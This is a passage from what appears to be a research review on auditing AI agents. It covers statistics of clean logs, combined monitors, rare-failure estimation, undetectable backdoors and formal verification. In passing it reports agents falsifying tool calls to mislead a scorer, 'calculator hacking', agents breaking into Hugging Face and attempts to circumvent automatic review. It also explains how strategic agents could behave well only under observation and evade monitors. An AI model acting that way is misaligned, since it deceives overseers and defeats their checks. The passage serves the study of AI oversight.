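| What must be infeasible | Forging a digital signature | Solving certain problems about lattices (first kind) or finding faint structure planted in random data (second kind) |

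In the black-box version of the backdoor, finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a digital signature. If one input in $2^{128}$ triggered the backdoor, running a billion random tests a second for a hundred years would have about a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of finding one. But this version doesn't hide the backdoor from a tester who reads the model's code.

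In the white-box version, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. Telling these from truly random numbers would require solving one of the infeasible problems. If no run in the log used the key, recorded activations wouldn't help either, because a tester with the weights could already compute them.

These results show what a malicious trainer could do. They don't estimate how many models contain backdoors or suggest that ordinary training creates them, and the white-box proof doesn't cover the large Transformers used in today's agents. Cruder backdoors may well be detectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that those planted through corrupted training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. The theorem still means that an auditor who distrusts the developer can't treat an unsuccessful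 search as proof that a model has no backdoor.

An auditor may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. If the training method is standard, an outside party can supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the developer used them. Extra training may not work, because a signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the auditor knows roughly how large the secret input changes that trigger the backdoor are.

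### Combining imperfect evidence

Courts and doctors routinely reach sound conclusions from several unreliable sources, and an auditor could do the same with reasoning, activations and outside records. Suppose three independent checks have these invented error rates:

| Check | Flags deceptive runs | Flags honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reading the reasoning | 80% | 5% |
| Probe on activations | 60% | 10% |
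| Comparison with outside records | 40% | 2% |

If all three checks flag a run, the odds that it is deceptive rise by a factor of $16 \times 6 \times 20 = 1{,}920$. Even if only one run in 1,000 is deceptive, a run flagged by all three has about a 66% chance of being deceptive. If none of the checks flags a run, the odds fall by a factor of about 17.

OpenAI's tests give this argument some support. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage a simulated system, monitors given the model's actions caught far more than those given only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor designed for the test, with access to the whole run, missed almost nothing. OpenAI's production system less reliably gave these cases its highest priority.

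Multiplying the factors from each check is valid only if the checks fail independently and their error rates hold outside the test. If the model learned to control its reasoning and the first monitor's detection rate fell from 80% to 20%, finding nothing on all three checks would lower the odds by a factor of about 4 instead of 17. A model that recognised a test could also change its reasoning, activations and actions together, so that all three looked normal. A mail gateway's record is more independent, but it contains no direct evidence of motive.

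## What a clean record says about future behaviour

Suppose a firm's email agent has completed a million tasks without breaking the firm's policy. The log is unaltered, complete and true, and the named system produced it. The firm wants to know how likely the agent is to break the policy next month. If a gate enforces a rule, the argument about the gate already covers future runs. But no gate can enforce a rule such as "never mislead a client", so the past record may be the firm's main evidence of whether the agent will follow it.

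### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent violates the policy on any one task. If $p$ never changes and the tasks are independent, the probability of $n$ clean tasks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any value of $p$ that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

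$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, after a million tasks without a violation, an auditor can be 95% confident that the agent violates the policy on at most three tasks in a million. If the agent then handles ten million tasks a day, that limit would mean 30 violations a day. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but a million tasks aren't enough to show it.

A busier agent accumulates clean tasks faster, but it also has more chances to fail, and the two effects cancel. After a clean period of any length, the rule of three still allows an average of up to three violations in the next period of the same length, whether the agent does a thousand tasks a day or ten million. Showing that an agent averages less than one violation a year therefore takes three clean years at a constant workload.

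### The Bayesian calculation

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit. To calculate the probability that next month will be clean, an auditor also needs a prior, which states how plausible each value of $p$ was before anyone saw the log. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $n$ clean tasks, Bayes' theorem turns it into the density $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. Averaging $(1-p)^m$ over this density gives the probability that the next $m$ tasks are also clean:

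$$\int_0^1 (n+1)(1-p)^{n+m}\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After a million clean tasks, the next task is almost certain to be clean, but the chance that the next million are all clean is about one half. If the system does ten million tasks a day, the chance that the next day's tasks are all clean is 9%.

The uniform prior is pessimistic, because it assigns a 50% chance to the agent violating the policy on more than half its tasks. It also assigns zero probability to the agent never violating it. Suppose a second auditor gives that possibility 1% and spreads the other 99% uniformly. After the same million tasks, this auditor would be 99.99% sure that the agent never violates the policy. The two auditors disagree because of their priors, and they can't tell from a log without failures which prior was better.

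### Ultra-high reliability

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Civil aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what failure-free testing could show about software held to such a standard. They found that, starting from a prior that represents ignorance, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another $t_0$ without failure. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of surviving a million must already believe, before testing starts, that the program has even odds of surviving nearly a million.

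In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. The paper allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can gather the same evidence in 16 days.

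AI agents partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli also point out that testers have to determine whether each result is correct, which can take longer than producing it. This may be true of an agent's longer tasks.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula as the rule of three to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If some of the cars cause deaths, estimating the rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to test claims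 about those. The same should hold for agents, whose records can measure frequent small violations well but provide almost no evidence about rare catastrophic ones.

### Adding evidence from outside the record

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) responds to Kalra and Paddock with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior but may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is below this value". The method uses the prior that gives the safety claim the least support among the many that fit the statement.

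Suppose the claim is that the agent violates the policy on at most one task in a million, and the assessor is already 80% confident that the rate is no higher than one in ten million. In the worst prior that fits, the other 20% lies just above one in a million. After $n$ clean tasks, the odds in favour of the claim are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{(1-10^{-7})^n}{(1-10^{-6})^n} \approx 4\,e^{0.9\,n/10^6}$$

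Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 1.7 million clean tasks, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. If the assessor starts at 90% confidence, 830,000 are enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that fairly high prior confidence could make testing driverless cars feasible. AI systems do fail in operation, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a version of the method that can also be used on records containing failures.

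The 80% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered using a developer's earlier successes as evidence. If all $n$ previous products met the standard, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one does is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five models that met the standard, the probability for the sixth would be 6/7, or about 86%. Even this figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to establish ultra-high dependability.

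### Related tasks and changing conditions

All the calculations so far treat tasks as independent, but violations by AI agents can come in clusters, as in the coordinated attack on Hugging Face. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which a failure can make the next failure more likely. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that one failure immediately follows another. If the overall rate is $p$, new clusters start at a rate of only about $p(1-\lambda)$ per task, so the rule of three becomes

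$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-\lambda)}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and a million clean tasks are still consistent with a failure rate of 30 in a million. If those tasks are 1,000 routine requests, each repeated 1,000 times, they may provide little more evidence than 1,000 different tasks.

The conditions in which a system operates also change. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that tests in one environment cannot predict its reliability in another. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and its successor. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may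 explain part of this variation.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving old evidence a reduced weight and combining it with evidence from the new setting, rather than counting it in full or discarding it. If each of a million old tasks counts as a tenth of a new one, together they count as 100,000 new tasks, and the limit on the violation rate rises from 3 to 30 in a million. The weight is a judgement about how similar the two settings are and can't be calculated from the log.

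### What an update does to the earlier record

*Safety Case Templates* requires the tested software to be the same version that the claim covers. On this strict view, every update to the model or harness resets the count of clean tasks to zero. If a firm updates its agent every two weeks, the current version never has more than two weeks of clean operation. By the rule of three, the firm could never rule out an average of three violations every two weeks.

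An update that fixes one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Even good fixes tend to improve reliability less over time, because common faults usually appear first and fixing the rarer ones that remain prevents fewer failures. In one military control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

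ChatGPT recently developed a new fault. With GPT-5.1, it began using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT across the releases they studied. A clean record from the previous model would have given no warning of it.

Still, earlier records can help predict misbehaviour that is already common enough to measure. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways. Overall, their method was no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. But it was more accurate for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

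*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two ways to keep some of the value of earlier evidence after an update. One is to assume that the update improved the system and carry over part of the confidence. For an AI model, the auditor often doubts that assumption. The other, known as confidence bootstrapping, is to deploy in stages, so that exposure starts small and grows as clean operation accumulates. Staging limits the damage from frequent faults but gives less protection against a fault that appears only at full scale.

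### Misbehaviour under a condition missing from the log

More tasks can't reduce uncertainty about behaviour that depends on a condition the log doesn't contain. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent violates the policy only under condition $C$, and a 90% chance that it never does. $C$ occurs nowhere in the log. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(\text{conditional}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{never}\mid\text{clean})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{conditional})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{never})}$$

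Both hypotheses make a clean log certain, so the last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is 1. The suspicion stays at 10% after a million tasks and after a billion. An ordinary random fault gives a very different result:

| What the auditor suspects, with 10% probability | Chance of a million clean tasks if true | Suspicion after the clean log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent violates the policy at random, once in 100,000 tasks | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
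| The agent violates the policy only under $C$ | 100% | 10% |

The condition $C$ may be innocent, such as a date format the agent has never met. A strategic agent, which behaves well as long as it expects someone to check, is more worrying. If $C$ is "the agent is confident that nobody will find out", it may never occur in a recorded run, especially if the agent can recognise tests. Even if $C$ did occur, the log might not show it.

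A clean record can even increase the suspicion that an agent is strategic. Suppose an honest agent accidentally violates the policy once in a million tasks on average. It has a 37% chance of completing a million tasks without a violation, while a strategic agent that makes no such mistakes has a 100% chance. A million clean tasks would then raise the probability that the agent is strategic from 10% to 23%.

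This argument applies to everything, including bridges and colleagues, since anything might fail under a condition that hasn't occurred yet. But the calculation doesn't justify the initial 10%. If the auditor had started at one in a billion, the suspicion would have stayed there. The auditor therefore has to justify the starting figure with evidence about how developers trained the agent and how similar agents behave. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls to mislead a scorer, which is some evidence that agents adapt to the reader they expect.

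### Tests that create the condition

An auditor can try to create $C$ rather than wait for it, by varying the tasks widely and designing some to tempt the agent. Let $h$ be the probability that one such test creates the condition and exposes the violation. If the suspicion is correct, $k$ independent tests all come out clean with probability $(1-h)^k$. A run of 300 clean tests reduces a suspicion of 10% to about 0.5% if $h$ is 1%, but leaves it almost unchanged if $h$ is one in a million. Nobody knows $h$ for a strategic agent, and for a backdoor that needs a secret key it is practically zero.

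Adversarial tests also don't show how common failures are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain that this is because automated searches find severe failures by concentrating on the prompts that cause them. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". One example of a catastrophic failure may still be reason enough to stop a release.

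### Near misses

A log with no violations can contain near misses. Suppose a gate blocked 40 unapproved emails during the million tasks, and separate tests show that it lets through one such email in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives about four violations per 100 million tasks, far below the upper limit of three in a million that the clean record alone gives. This assumes the gate's mistakes are unrelated to what the agent attempts. An agent that looked for emails the gate would miss could violate the policy much more often.

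Eshra and colleagues use near misses in a similar way. Their method, RARETRAP, divides a rare outcome into steps that are each fairly common. If 10% of replies exceed one length, 10% of those exceed a second, greater length, and 10% of those exceed a third, then one reply in 1,000 exceeds all three. At each step, RARETRAP searches for new prompts close to those that produced the most extreme replies so far. It estimated how often models produce extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

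The resulting probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say those figures don't estimate how often a failure will occur in deployment. The method also requires a behaviour that varies by degree, such as reply length. An agent might go from complete honesty to serious deception with no intermediate steps to measure.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each test by measuring a probability instead of recording pass or fail. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small chance of complying with it. They found that the highest such probability in a set of $n$ requests, $Q(n)$, grows predictably with $n$, with $-\log Q(n)$ following a power law in $n$.

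Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 ($10^{-6}$) chance of getting a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) chance. The tenfold increase in requests has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of $10^{-2.67}$, or about 1 in 460, for the worst in 10,000 requests, and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee a serious problem without having seen a single harmful reply.

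Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They never forecast the risk for more than 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled, although deployed models handle billions. They also drew both sets of requests from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour.

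Other methods make the failure more common and then correct for having done so. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model that developers have fine-tuned to avoid a failure. They compare its token probabilities with those of the original model and then exaggerate the difference in the opposite direction:

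$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{tuned}}) - \log Z$$

The term $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Larger values make the failure more frequent. In one example, the model had to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand direct tests typically found no failures, but at $\alpha = 4.5$ the model failed in 124 of 1,024 tests. The researchers then extrapolated back to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

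In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled results. Reichherzer and colleagues remark that "zero is not a rate" and mention OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports attempts to circumvent automatic review in 0.0% of samples. Their method needs the full token probabilities of both models, and it estimates the rate of a failure that someone has already specified. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains an altered version of an agent's model to make the rare event more likely, without needing examples of it. It then uses importance sampling, which gives each result less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. This method estimates the probability for one fixed input, so the auditor still has to choose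 the right input.

Williams and colleagues predict how often a new model will misbehave by taking conversations from an earlier model's deployment, removing everything after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly across three releases (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but individual errors could be large. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software.

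Tests built from real conversations are also harder to recognise. A detector classified at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluation runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated deployment runs. This helps with an agent that behaves well only when it notices a test, but not with one whose condition $C$ never arose in earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, but warn that even this could miss failures that arise from a new model's new abilities.

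## Formal proof of behaviour and the results said to rule it out

Past records and tests can't rule out that an agent misbehaves only under a condition that has never come up. A mathematical proof about a program can, because it covers every possible input. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that produces such proofs. Some researchers want to require them before a very capable AI system may act. Others argue that certifying such a system as safe is mathematically impossible.

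### Actions that carry a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to physical equipment. Under a "provable contract", secure hardware would block a drone flight or DNA synthesis until it had checked a proof that the action complied with the rules.

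In their scheme, an AI may write both the program and the proof, but not the checker. Suppose a firm's policy allows an email only if someone has approved the file for the recipient or for a team the recipient belongs to. An agent that wants to send file 7c2e to Chen submits this invented proof:

```
1  Alvarez approved 7c2e for the finance team   signed: authorization server
2  Chen belongs to the finance team             signed: staff directory
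3  7c2e may go to Chen                          from 1 and 2, by the team rule
```

The agent may have searched thousands of approvals and team lists to find the first two lines. The checker only has to verify two signatures and confirm that the team rule permits line 3. If the agent invents an approval, the signature check fails, and if it skips a step, no rule matches. The firm doesn't need to trust the agent or understand how it found the proof.

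Long mathematical proofs are also harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be extremely hard, but a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python program that checks proofs in Metamath, a system for formal mathematics. The program's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

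A gate that releases an action only with a valid proof can save the proof in the log. An auditor can then run a separate copy of the checker on every entry and confirm that each recorded action met the formal rule, without relying on the gate's own check. The auditor still needs evidence that no email bypassed the gate and that the signed facts are true. If the staff directory wrongly lists Chen in the finance team, the proof is still valid, but the file goes to the wrong person. A zero-knowledge proof of inference wouldn't reveal that mistake.

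In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro proposes replacing legal liability with provable contracts. He expects AGI to defeat liability rules by getting around cybersecurity, hiding its origins and acting strategically. Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to its source, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took about 54 days to link the intrusion to its own agent. Provable contracts don't require this tracing because hardware checks them beforehand.

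### World model, specification and verifier

The email policy concerns only what the agent sends. Most safety goals concern consequences, such as nobody getting hurt, so a proof also needs an account of what an action leads to. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, propose a framework with three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
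- The safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is a level 1 world model, one that experts have fully audited is level 3, and one derived formally from the laws of physics is level 4. For verifiers, ad hoc testing is level 1, automated red-teaming is level 4, and a sound limit on the probability of failure is level 9. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above, which excludes nearly all the testing that AI developers do today.

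One of their examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and its world model covers the road, the weather, and how other drivers behave. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They propose using neural networks to discover an algorithm, using other AI tools to rewrite it as ordinary code, and then verifying the code. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework instead allows the AI to remain uninterpretable, provided the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe.

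### What has been proved so far

The best-known verified program is seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. When its developers completed the main proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and the proof about 200,000. The project took roughly 20 person-years.

AI is reducing that labour. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that AI-written programs came with a valid proof in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These rates come from benchmark tasks, so they don't show that an AI could write a verified operating system. Tegmark's team is, however, trying to verify the messaging app Signal.

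Proofs about neural networks cover much less. In 2017 researchers proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Newer tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually to prove that tiny changes to one picture won't change its label. No comparable proof exists for a whole large language model with hundreds of billions of parameters. In a toy example from *Provably Safe AI*, researchers used an automated tool to convert a network that had learned addition into Python code, then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Nobody has done this for a system that reads and writes email, so for now a firm could verify the gate around such an agent but not the model inside it.

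### Rice's theorem

Critics of formal verification often cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Let $\varphi_x$ be the function that program $x$ computes, which is undefined for any input on which the program runs forever. Let $P$ be a set of such functions, for example those that never output a certain newspaper's address. $P$ is non-trivial if it contains at least one computable function and leaves out at least one. Rice's theorem states that for every non-trivial $P$, no algorithm can decide for every program $x$ whether

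$$\varphi_x \in P$$

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program $M$ and input $w$, whether $M$ eventually stops when given $w$. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the newspaper rule. Given any $M$ and $w$, they could write a new program $N$ that does two things:

1. It ignores its own input and runs $M$ on $w$.
2. If that run finishes, it outputs the newspaper's address.

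$N$ breaks the rule if $M$ stops, and otherwise never outputs anything. The checker's answer for $N$ would therefore tell us whether $M$ stops, which no algorithm can determine in general. The same argument works for any non-trivial $P$, with step 2 running a program outside $P$ if programs that never produce output are in $P$, and a program in $P$ otherwise.

The theorem rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but we can still prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints "no" and stops will never output the address, as anyone can verify by reading it.

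The theorem also allows a checker that never approves an unsafe program but rejects some safe ones. Many programming languages already include such a checker. It rejects code that might confuse text with numbers, even when the code would have run correctly. A cautious checker would reject $N$ unless someone proved that $M$ never stops, and a firm would lose little by not deploying $N$. Omohundro discusses the halting problem in a reply to a critic and argues that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software if they design their systems to be verifiable.

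### The case against certifying AGI

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue more broadly that no certifier of AGI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. An infallible certifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

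The argument for systems with unlimited inputs rests on Rice's theorem. Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can certify any one fixed, finite system, but the search may take too long to be practical. Chess, for example, is finite, but he estimates that it has about $10^{44}$ positions. If a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory is true, some safety questions about finite systems have no efficient general method. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem also implies that no algorithm can settle such questions for all finite configurations at once.

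Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find. This holds for a formal model of the computer, but the proof could be far too long to write down, since a machine with one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states.

An engineer who accepts Gumbau Mezquita's result can still choose which of the three qualities to give up, and one who uses a proof-checking gate gives up completeness. Gumbau Mezquita lists proof-carrying code as a containment method, with the drawback that the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. He therefore agrees with Tegmark and Omohundro about what such a gate does. How much useful work it would block depends on the task, and no general theorem can settle that.

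### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also considers a system that modifies itself, using a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the rule preserves a program's safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because whether the rule preserves that status is a non-trivial property of what the program computes.

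He concludes from this that even if the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. One of his own examples shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is correct. His conclusion does hold for some other modification rules. For example, if each successor runs the old program on the input 0 and emails the newspaper if the run finishes, then predicting whether a safe program's successor is safe requires solving the halting problem.

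He also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have lasting certification. But a system can keep changing and stay certified if a fixed checker installs each new version only when it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. If the first version met the specification, so does every later version that runs. The same step-by-step argument showed that a gate enforces the approval requirement. The system has to wait for the checker before it runs new code, and sometimes has to give up a safe improvement because it can't find a proof. It must also be unable to alter or bypass the checker.

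### Whether a supervisor must be as capable as the system

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if no simple program can certify an AGI, using another AGI to supervise it leads to an endless regress. A weaker supervisor observes only part of the system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave in the parts it doesn't observe. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this problem is itself an AGI that needs supervising.

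His proof that weak supervisors fail assumes a verifier that looks only at a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. He constructs a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a sound argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't cover a verifier that reads the program. For example, an engineer can read a ten-line gate and establish what it does with infinitely many possible emails.

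A proof checker also doesn't have to be as capable as the system that found the proof. The 300-line Metamath checker can check proofs that it could never have found. And it doesn't rewrite itself, whereas Gumbau Mezquita's regress theorem assumes that every supervisor does.

A related claim also leaves room for proof checking. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports ongoing work showing that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. But by definition, whenever the answer to such a problem is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. An untrusted AI could search for that evidence and hand it over.

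The regress is more serious when nobody can state the question formally. A 300-line program can't determine whether an email misleads a client, and any model able to do so would itself need checking.

### Abilities that nobody predicted

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can reliably monitor an advanced AI system for new capabilities before they appear. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict accurately, for any input and in time to intervene, which advanced capabilities the system might show. This requires much more than detecting cheating in a model's written reasoning.

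He gives several reasons. GPT-4 could play chess and write programs, although its developers hadn't explicitly trained it to do either. Evaluators can't test for a skill they haven't thought of, and a system that detects that it is being tested may hide what it can do. Running some complex systems may be the only way to learn what they will do. He also cites work by Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors.

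Apart from the backdoor result, these arguments are informal. One is circular, because Yampolskiy says emergent properties can't be detected in advance "by definition". He grants that researchers can predict general trends and perhaps some specific capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face makes it easy to accept his more modest claim that some abilities will surprise evaluators.

A proof about an email gate doesn't depend on predicting new abilities, but an agent with an unexpected skill might find a way around the gate.

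### When the model or the specification is wrong

A proof concerns symbols, and someone has to establish that the symbols match the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is mainly about this problem. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain faults in the code, but it didn't guarantee that every transistor would work or that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of Mars missions have failed, with software responsible for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

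Many AI risks involve things that are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a new virus can't harm people would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed starting data, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does.

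Other people's software can be just as hard to model. A commenter on Dickson's essay asks how anyone could prove that a program won't send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a description of every such server, including its bugs. A proof that OpenAI's agents couldn't harm Hugging Face would have had to include the flaws the agents later used to break in.

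The specification can be wrong even if the world model is perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, which current probes can't provide. Developers could instead train a classifier to recognise harm and refer to it in the specification. The verifier could then prove that every message passes the classifier, but harmful messages that the classifier fails to recognise would pass too. A capable system under pressure to get messages through might find many such messages.

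Dickson also asks how buyers can know that the machine they receive is the one described in the proof. He argues that checking this would take continuous, intrusive inspection, and someone using a chatbot over the internet couldn't inspect anything. Hardware attestation partly addresses this problem for software on a remote server.

### The proponents' answers

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the uncertainty in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model over $n$ steps will then meet it in reality with probability at least

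$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the guarantee over a million steps is only 37%. If it is one in a billion, the guarantee is 99.9%, but by the rule of three, justifying that $\epsilon$ through testing alone would take about three billion correct predictions in a row. The proof therefore moves much of the statistical problem from the agent to the world model. This is still useful, because evidence about the world model can remain valid after a developer updates the agent, while the agent's own clean record may not. But an agent that plans well may lead the world into unusual situations where the model is less accurate, so tests on ordinary data could underestimate $\epsilon$.

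Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, so the paper suggests a model that lists a range of actions a person might take, without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever action the person chooses. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy but leaves the system fewer actions that can be proved safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only the few things a plan depends on, while a verifier's model has to cover everything relevant that could go wrong. They reply more persuasively that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that others can examine them.

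Another answer is to prove narrower claims. One reader of Dickson's essay objects that he attacks a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, which doesn't ask for proof that a DNA sequence is harmless to every human body. Their near-term examples include a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log into without valid credentials, and AI chips with a built-in time limit. These specifications are short enough for people to check, but they leave gaps. For example, a synthesiser that blocks a list of known pathogens could still make a new one.

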